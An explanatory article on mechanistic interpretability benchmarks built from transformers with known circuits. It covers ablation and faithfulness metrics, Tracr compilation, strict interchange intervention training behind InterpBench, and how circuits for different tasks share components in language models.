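# Interpretability benchmarks with known circuits that share components

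## Why test interpretability methods on models whose circuits are known?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. A typical finding identifies a few parts of the network and describes what each one does. Such findings are hard to check because the algorithm came out of training and nobody wrote it down. To make checking possible, researchers choose an algorithm, decide which parts of a small network should carry out each step, and train the network accordingly. They then see whether an interpretability method finds those parts. In most benchmarks of this kind, each network does a single task. A newer variant trains one network on several tasks whose algorithms use the same parts, which makes the parts harder to interpret and the test more realistic.

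### Transformers and circuits

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that follow in a way that later circuit research has largely kept. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore only the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, a score for each possible next token.

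Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then brings across a weighted mix of what it reads there. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing the vector through a layer of neurons that is typically four times as wide as the stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add together, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, the early language model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

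Each component reads from a shared sum and adds its output to it, so any component can directly affect every later one. The model's computational graph has the components as nodes and these direct effects as edges. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges in that graph that carries out a given task.

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm could solve this task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and a group called name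 movers copies the remaining name to the output.

### Ablation and faithfulness

To test whether a circuit does a task, researchers switch off, or ablate, everything else in the model and check what the model still gets right. Ablating a component means replacing its output, and three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This can disturb the model more than the experimenter intended, because later components may depend on the average of that output as if it were a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name belongs in this spot but removes which name it is. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other input.

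Even when a model's algorithm is fully known, which edges belong to its circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer, built with the compiler Tracr, that outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The model uses one edge only for the token positions it carries. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation preserves this information and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information and breaks the model, which makes the edge seem essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of this model's circuit, but when scored against the circuit that resample ablation implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

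Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

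### Telling two algorithms apart

Faithfulness concerns which components matter, not what they compute. The main experimental tool for studying what they compute is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on one input (the base), replaces a component's output with the value it had on another input (the source), and lets the rest of the computation continue as usual. The operation is the same as in resample ablation, but here the experimenter predicts in advance what the model's output should be after the replacement.

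Two different programs can compute d = a + b + c. One adds a and b first and then adds c, while the other adds all three in one step. Each program is called a high-level model, a short statement of an algorithm that the transformer, the low-level model, might follow. The programs give the same answer on every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this task to show how an intervention can. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), with answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with answer 15. In the two-step program, replacing the base's partial sum a + b with the source's changes the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The one-step program has no partial sum to replace. It computes only the total, and replacing that with the source's total gives 15.

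The next step is to do the same in the transformer, at the component that is supposed to hold the partial sum. If the output is 12, the two-step program has passed the test. If it is 15 or anything else, the hypothesis about that component is wrong.

One pair of inputs is not enough, though, and this pair happens to be a poor one. Every number in the source exceeds its partner in the base by three, so a program that adds b and c first would also produce 12. A less regular source separates the candidates:

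| Quantity taken from the source | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

This is why Geiger and colleagues require the match to hold for all pairs of inputs, and why researchers in practice report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the transformer and the program agree. A component that passed along a and b separately, without adding them, would produce the same outputs as one that held their sum. The swap therefore shows which values affect the output through a component, but the arithmetic inside has to be determined another way, for instance by also testing earlier and later components.

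Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned an ordinary trained network, GPT-2 small, until it added three numbers without error, then ran such tests layer by layer. Up to layer 4 they could locate the three numbers separately, and at layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, the program that starts with a + b fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2's attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the model can use a while it processes b, but not c. However, none of the partial-sum programs fitted these layers well. The network seems to hold different quantities for different inputs, so it provides no single right answer for grading an interpretability method.

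### The validation problem

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, and that nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about.

When a model's true circuit is unknown, researchers have usually tested methods against a circuit that people found by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which describes the automatic search method ACDC, used the indirect-object circuit as its ground truth, although it reports a logit difference of only 3.24 for that circuit, compared with 4.11 for the full model. In one run, ACDC returned nine of the circuit's 26 heads, and those nine together were sufficient for the task. ACDC may have missed the other seventeen, or the hand-found circuit may include more heads than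 it needs, though Wang and colleagues, who found it, had reported that each head made at least a small difference. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the hand-found circuit may itself be wrong.

Wang and colleagues reported evidence that their circuit was incomplete. When they ablated all the name movers at once, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference dropped by just 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. They therefore added a stricter test, called completeness. If the circuit C is the whole mechanism, then C and the full model M should perform about equally well after any set of components K in C is removed from both. That means |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K, where F is the logit difference. The gap was small for random choices of K, but a search for the worst case found sets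 where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the model must have routes to the answer that the circuit lacks. The study also did not examine the MLPs, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. A method that reports something outside the published circuit may therefore be wrong, or may have found something the study missed.

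Using well-known circuits as tests creates another problem. Some researchers now use language models as agents to carry out interpretability work, and an agent whose answer matches the published circuit may have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its head types and "canonical" head numbers.

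The faithfulness score needs validating as much as the methods do, so it can't replace reference circuits on its own. Miller and colleagues re-measured the same indirect-object circuit with small changes to the procedure: ablating edges instead of nodes, resampling instead of averaging, and using all token positions instead of selected ones. The score, originally 87%, rose above 100% under some combinations and fell below 0% under others. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name.

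Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They took reference circuits from GPT-2-style language models and from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, and made rivals of equal size by swapping some components or connections. They then checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on fresh prompts. On one InterpBench task, with zero ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival. These worse circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resample ablation, the error rate on that task fell to 1.1%, and the errors made a negligible difference to how often the answers matched. This should make the zero-ablation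 result less worrying, as should the paper's use of resampling to judge which circuit is better, which may favor resample ablation. Even with resampling throughout, some rankings among the rival circuits were wrong on all fourteen tasks.

A circuit that scores perfectly may not be the only explanation of a model's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR without error when run alone. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

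A known circuit provides the reference that all these cases lack, one independent of the scores being examined. A compiler such as Tracr can write the circuit into a model's weights, or a method such as SIIT can train a model to implement it. Either way, the builders know which components they assigned to each step. The reference covers some claims better than others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which builds its own benchmark on InterpBench, notes that such datasets have so far tested whether a method locates the right components, but rarely whether it correctly explains what those components do.

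### Why the tasks are puzzles about brackets and letters

People who build these models mostly choose small algorithmic tasks, such as deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced, because a person can write down the whole algorithm. For brackets, the algorithm keeps a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the total never drops below zero and ends at zero. A few lines of code can then label as many strings as training requires and compute the correct result of each intermediate step for each string.

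The intermediate values matter most because interchange interventions need them. For example, the base string "(())" passes both checks, while the source string "())(" has a total that ends at zero but dips to −1 on the way. If the source's result for the "never below zero" check replaces the base's, the verdict on the base should change to unbalanced. If the source's result for the "ends at zero" check replaces the base's, the verdict should stay the same. The program gives the expected verdict for any pair of strings and any step. We have no such program for "When Mary and John went to the store", so the expected result has to come from a hypothesis about GPT-2.

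Removing duplicates is another task of this kind: "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a", with a blank wherever a letter repeats the one just before it. The steps also suit the parts of a transformer, since an attention head can move the previous letter to the current position and an MLP can then compare the two letters. But these tasks are far simpler than anything in ordinary text, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on language.

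### One task per model

These models are also too easy in a second way. Researchers keep finding single neurons in language and vision models that respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and so are attention heads that do the same. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing polysemanticity with superposition, its most popular explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, using directions that are nearly at right angles. A layer that does this must have some neurons that respond to several features, but neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and some of its neurons will then fire when either number is large. These neurons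 look polysemantic, even though there are only two features and more than enough dimensions for both.

If a model has no more features than dimensions, and the features' directions are all at right angles to each other, a rotation of the activations can in principle align each feature with its own axis. Under superposition, where features outnumber dimensions, no rotation can do this. Researchers have therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each direction represents one meaningful feature. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it is still unclear whether superposition is literally true of language models or only a useful way to think about them. SAEs therefore need tests with known answers at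 least as much as circuit searches do.

The first InterpBench models could not provide that test. Gupta and colleagues note that a network with a known circuit should be a good trial for SAEs, because an SAE should recover the values that the circuit computes. They did not evaluate SAEs because each of their models performs one task and has too few features to show superposition. A network trained on one task may also have spare capacity that a network trained on several lacks. When Méloux and colleagues trained their three-neuron-wide networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. GPT-2 small uses its 144 heads and 12 MLPs for grammar, names, dates, quotations and everything else it can do, and there is evidence that its circuits overlap. A benchmark in which every component has at most one job doesn't test whether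 a method can separate two jobs that share a component.

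## How is a known circuit trained into a transformer?

Researchers need a reliable way to put one known circuit into a transformer before they can put in several. A compiler can write a circuit directly into the weights, but the result doesn't resemble a trained network. Ordinary training produces natural-looking weights, but the network may learn a different algorithm. The method behind InterpBench combines the two by training a second transformer to follow a compiled model's algorithm step by step.

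### Programs that a transformer can run

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) defined RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. A RASP program handles whole sequences at once, starting with the input tokens and their positions and building new sequences of the same length from them.

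In RASP, elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program uses select and aggregate together. Select compares every pair of positions and marks which ones each position should read from, like an attention pattern. Aggregate then averages a value over the marked positions, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

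Three lines are enough to compute, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 at every x and 0 everywhere else. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. Miller and colleagues compared ablation methods on a compiled version of this program.

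### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. The compiler first converts the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each node can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using hand-designed weight patterns. An MLP for discrete values, for example, is a lookup table. In an attention head, the compiler scales up the attention scores so much that the selected positions get almost equal weight and the others get almost none.

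Tracr then assigns these pieces to layers so that each one comes after the pieces it depends on. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream throughout the network, orthogonal to those of every other variable.

The compiled model for the three-line program has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The input starts with a special token that the program ignores. For the input "x a c x", the computation goes like this:

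| Value | Computed by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | MLP, layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | Attention head, layer 2 | 1st | 1st–2nd | 1st–3rd | 1st–4th |
| frac_prevs | Attention head, layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This program needs an MLP followed by attention, but each transformer layer must have attention followed by an MLP. The model therefore has two layers, and the attention in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing. The circuit consists of the MLP in layer 1, which reads the tokens, and one head in layer 2, which reads the positions and the MLP's result. The model's output comes from that head.

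Writing programs in RASP takes practice, which limited the supply of compiled models. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them. Given 20 examples and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4-turbo produced correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks (56%), compared with 96% when it could write in Python. A program counted as correct if it compiled and matched a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs, and if the compiled transformer matched the program on the same inputs. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and released 121 in all. Most have 3 to 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43.

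### What is wrong with compiled weights?

Gupta and colleagues write that Tracr models, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations, store nothing in superposition, and use only a small part of their activations for the task. Each variable also lies along its own axis of the residual stream, so printing the activations reveals the algorithm. An interpretability method could do well on Tracr models by exploiting these properties, then fail on models that lack them.

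Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are still useful for testing methods, though not for developing them. They think a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones, so a failure on Tracr models counts against it. Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a "minimum bar", but say that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. If so, a failure is hard to interpret, since the compiled model's strange weights could have caused it.

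One way to make a compiled model less tidy is to compress it. Lindner and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising changes to the final output and to each layer's output. For the program that counts x's, they cut the dimensions from 14 to about 6 with almost no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model stopped representing letters that the task didn't require and stored the position features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

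On a sorting program, however, the compressed model worked differently from the compiled one. It sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The compiled model stored each token's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number along one dimension. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly, even though most of its weights had stayed frozen. Compression also leaves unused parts unchanged, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so a component that was entirely zero before is still zero afterwards.

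The alternative is to train a new transformer from scratch and constrain what happens inside it. Weiss and colleagues had already tried a simple version, penalising a small transformer whenever its attention patterns differed from those of a RASP program. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, with patterns that closely resembled the program's. But the penalty only constrained which positions each head attended to, not what information the head moved from them or what the MLPs did with it.

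### Training with swapped activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, found a way to constrain the information itself. Interchange interventions had served as a test of networks that were already trained. Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses the same operation as a training signal: swap an activation in the transformer, make the matching swap in the high-level model, and adjust the transformer's weights until the outputs agree. The loss for one high-level variable is

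L_IIT = Σ over (b, s) of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(T, b, s, Π(V)) )

where:

- b and s are the base and source inputs, and the sum runs over pairs of them.
- H is the high-level model and V is one of its variables, such as is_x.
- T is the transformer whose weights are being learned.
- Π(V) is the component, or set of components, assigned to carry V. The map Π is the correspondence between the two models.
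- IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on input b when V has the value that it would have on input s.
- Loss measures the difference between the two outputs, for example by cross-entropy when the answer is a category or by squared error when it is a number.

During training, the error signal passes back from the output through the swapped activation into the run on the source input. This trains the weights before the swap to produce the right value and the weights after it to use that value correctly.

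Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four input pairs. The high-level model stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are 1.

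With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the high-level model two 1s, so it outputs "true". The network gets h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.5 from the base, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs "false". With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 possible swaps, and 6 of them fail in this way. The network has perfect ordinary accuracy, but its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. After a single IIT update, all 32 swaps give the right answer.

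If the loss is exactly zero over all pairs of inputs, every such swap has the same effect in both models. The reverse need not hold. For example, the AND network has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% after its update, but its loss is still above zero because the loss depends on how strongly the network favours the right answer.

### What IIT leaves unconstrained

Both hidden units in the AND network have a counterpart in the high-level model. In a larger transformer, many components have no counterpart, and IIT never intervenes on them. Gupta and colleagues show why this is a problem with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a low-level model with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The low-level model can give the right answer every time and pass every IIT swap even though the other two nodes affect the output.

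For example, suppose the output is the sum of three nodes, A = 3x, B = x + 2 and C = −x. Only A is in the circuit, where it is supposed to carry the value 3x. The base input is x = 1, which gives an output of 5, and the source input is x = 4, which gives 14.

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Source | 12 | 6 | −4 | 14 |
| Base, with A from the source | 12 | 3 | −1 | 14 |
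| Base, with B from the source | 3 | 6 | −1 | 8 |
| Base, with C from the source | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |

Replacing 3x with 12 in the high-level model gives 12 + 2 = 14, so the swap of A succeeds, and IIT checks nothing else. But B and C both respond to the input, and swapping either one alone makes the answer wrong, because their effects cancel only when both come from the same run.

The node in the circuit may also do less than its label describes. If A only passed on x, and a later unlabelled node multiplied it by three, swapping A would again give 14. In either case, the benchmark would penalize an interpretability method for correctly reporting the unlabelled nodes.

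### Strict IIT

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the components outside the circuit and called the result strict IIT, or SIIT. The new term, the strictness loss, is

L_strict = Σ over (b, s) of Loss( y_b, IntInv(T, b, s, U) )

Here U is a component of the transformer that corresponds to nothing in the high-level model, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. If U is outside the circuit, giving it the value from another input should not change the answer. In the example, swapping B gives 8 when the answer should still be 5, so the loss is large.

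The strictness loss disappears if B and C stop varying with x, for instance if B is always 2 and C is always 0. B still supplies the "+ 2", although it is officially outside the circuit. The loss allows such constant contributions because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Zero ablation removes the constant, which is one reason it can still make a component outside the circuit look important.

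Training goes through pairs of inputs from the dataset, and for each batch it performs three updates:

1. It picks a variable in the high-level model at random, swaps it there and in the corresponding part of the transformer, and updates the weights to reduce the IIT loss.
2. It picks an unassigned component at random, swaps it in the transformer alone, and updates the weights to reduce the strictness loss.
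3. It runs the transformer normally and updates the weights to reduce the ordinary error, which Gupta and colleagues call the behaviour loss. Without this step the transformer might do well only when someone intervenes on it.

For the main models, the IIT and behaviour losses each had a weight of 1, while the strictness loss had a weight from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. In a trial on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values let components outside the circuit affect the output more, and higher values made the transformer follow the high-level model less closely. The random seed also affected the results a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

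Training stops when two accuracies reach 100% on held-out inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is measured on swaps inside the circuit, and strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the transformer's output unchanged. These requirements are much harder to meet than those of ordinary training, which requires only correct answers, and meeting them justifies calling the circuit known.

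### How InterpBench is built

InterpBench contains 86 models trained in this way, 85 of which follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include removing consecutive duplicates, labelling tokens as rare or common, and checking whether numbers are prime. For each program, the Tracr-compiled transformer is the high-level model, and a new transformer learns to match it.

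Gupta and colleagues gave the new transformers up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. This leaves some heads outside the circuit for a discovery method to reject. Each head in the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer. For example, a two-layer transformer that counts x's, with four heads per layer, has eight heads and two MLPs, but its circuit uses only one of each.

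The remaining model does a simplified version of the indirect-object task. RASP is a poor fit for this task because, as Lindner and colleagues note, it cannot express components that make some next tokens more likely and others less so. Gupta and colleagues instead wrote a high-level model by hand. It has three steps, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. The first step finds a repeated name, the second passes that name on as one to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. The transformer has six layers with four heads each, and each step corresponds to a whole layer.

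Most InterpBench models took between one and eight hours to train on one GPU. Others who have used the method report that it can be slow or unreliable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also tests methods on the language model Llama 3.1, includes a new version of the indirect-object model that took 70 hours to train on one H100 GPU. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied SIIT to 30 programs from TracrBench and kept only the 8 models that passed its reconstruction check. The benchmark leaves out programs that could not be trained in successfully, so it probably over-represents algorithms that are easy to train in.

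### Do the trained models keep to their circuits?

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the indirect-object model and 16 of the RASP models in detail, and added the other 69 RASP models later. Their main check is the node effect, which is how often swapping a single component changes the transformer's answer. It should be close to zero for components outside the circuit and clearly higher for those inside it.

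Tracr models show this pattern by construction. Models trained with plain IIT do not: components outside the circuit consistently had large effects, so the problem in the 3x + 2 example also arises in practice. With SIIT the effects outside the circuit nearly disappeared. Some of the results were:

| SIIT model | Effect of components in the circuit | Effect of components outside it |
|---|---|---|
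| Proportion of x's | 1.00 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.37–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.13–1.00 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Simplified indirect object | 0.48–1.00 | 0.00–0.001 |

A component inside the circuit can have an effect below 1 without being faulty, since two inputs can share an intermediate value, or differ in one without changing the answer. The copying model is odder, because one component of its official circuit has no effect. The model that counts x's was apparently the hardest to constrain to its circuit. It needed the highest strictness weight, 10, and one component outside the circuit still changed the answer in 9% of swaps, counting any output shift of 0.05 or more as a change.

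Training continued until swaps outside the circuit stopped changing the output, so the low node effects there mostly confirm that the training worked as intended. Mean ablation is a slightly more independent check because the models weren't trained for it. It gave almost the same results, with effects of at most 0.09 for components outside the circuit. But like the training, it changed only one component at a time. For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues instead swapped random groups of outside components during training, so that one could not stand in for another. Those models came very close to 100% on both accuracies but did not always reach it.

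In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then used InterpBench's technique to train 100 transformers with varying architectures for each algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

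The researchers then compared the models' internal activations, without using the labels or looking for circuits. Their score is high when implementations of one algorithm cannot be distinguished from those of another by this comparison. It was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the trained-in algorithm recognisably affects the activations. Part of that effect may come from the hard-coded model rather than the algorithm itself, since all 100 versions learned to match the same one.

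### Do they resemble naturally trained models?

Gupta and colleagues also compared SIIT models with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks using only the right answers. For the task of counting x's, they plotted histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix. They measured the difference between two such histograms with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

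Their second comparison used ACDC, the automatic search method. They ran it on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the parts it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. If two models respond similarly to the method, their accuracies should be correlated across thresholds. The correlations are averages over five tasks.

| Compared with natural models | Tracr | IIT | SIIT |
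|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight histograms | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracy under ACDC | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On both measures, SIIT models are far closer to natural models than Tracr models are. Plain IIT models are marginally closer than SIIT models, perhaps because IIT leaves more of the network unconstrained, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a firm claim.

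The comparisons show that SIIT models lack the worst peculiarities of compiled weights, but both measures are fairly superficial. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy its function but leave the histogram unchanged. The SIIT and natural models in the ACDC comparison also had the same architecture as the compiled ones, without the spare heads that the released benchmark models have. The gradients of SIIT models are very small, possibly because training pushed both accuracies to 100%. This may be unusual, and it could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have on a language model.

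### One circuit per model

Each of these models still has only one algorithmic circuit, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them. They consider the benchmark a minimum test for circuit discovery, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in these models will not give faithful results in the most advanced ones.

They suggest two extensions. The first is to assign variables to subspaces within a component. SIIT as they used it fixes which MLP carries a value, but not which neurons or directions inside that MLP represent it, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find those directions. The second is to train many circuits into each model. The strictness loss allows this because it keeps components outside a circuit constant only on inputs from that circuit's task. A head that is unused when the model counts x's could still be used when the input is a string of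 brackets.

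## Do circuits in language models share components?

Training several circuits into the same components makes a benchmark more realistic only if circuits overlap in language models too. Researchers who compare circuits across tasks usually find overlap. The amount depends heavily on what they count, and they disagree about what the overlap means.

### Measuring overlap

The most common measure is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union. For two circuits A and B,

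J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if the circuits are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium that have 25 attention heads in common. One circuit has four more heads and the other has three more, so 32 heads occur in at least one of them, and the reported overlap of 78% is 25/32. Someone who asked instead what share of each circuit's heads also belongs to the other would get 86% and 89%. The gap between these measures widens when one circuit is much smaller. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, also divide the intersection by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 whenever the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one.

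The choice of unit matters more. Suppose two tasks both use a head H and the MLP blocks M1 and M2. In the first task, H feeds M1 and M1 feeds M2. In the second, H and M1 both feed M2 directly. The two circuits have the same components but share only one of three distinct edges (M1 to M2), so the index for edges is 0.33. If each task also uses different neurons inside the two blocks, the circuits share no neurons.

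These numbers should be compared with the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between circuits found for the same task. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of a model's parts have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. Circuits for the same task overlap by less than 1, because repeated searches don't find the same circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran the search method ACDC repeatedly on a task in which a model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. With fresh inputs of the same kind, the edges of two circuits overlapped by 0.80 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and by 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion). Yet a circuit from one run did practically as well on the other run's test inputs as on its own. An edge overlap of 0.4 between circuits for two different tasks could therefore be about as high as the method allows.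 *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports average edge overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task.

High overlap can also result from how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten top-ranked heads in two versions of a transformer that predicts proof steps, one of which had three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. The Jaccard index was 0.67. But many heads had the same score, and the code broke ties by list order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.03.

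Because of such problems, some researchers also measure overlap by how well one task's circuit performs another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses cross-task faithfulness, which is the model's score on task A with only the edges of task B's circuit intact, divided by the score of A's own circuit. Two circuits can do well on this measure even if they share few edges. The result again depends on whether the unit is an edge or a component. Makou and colleagues kept only the edges shared by the circuits for all their input types, and got accuracies between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, as most earlier studies do, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99.

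### Related tasks

Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Their second task, Colored Objects, looks quite different. The prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. But both tasks require the model to pick one of several candidates from the text and copy it.

The model solves Colored Objects much as it solves the indirect-object task. In both, early heads detect the repeated word (the object, in Colored Objects), and late mover heads copy a candidate to the output. In the middle step, three "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task. The content gatherer heads collect information about the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues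 stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to random guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they didn't help because they suppressed all the colours about equally. Merullo and colleagues therefore adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% figure. That figure comes from one extraction per task and covers only attention heads, since Merullo and colleagues did not patch the MLPs.

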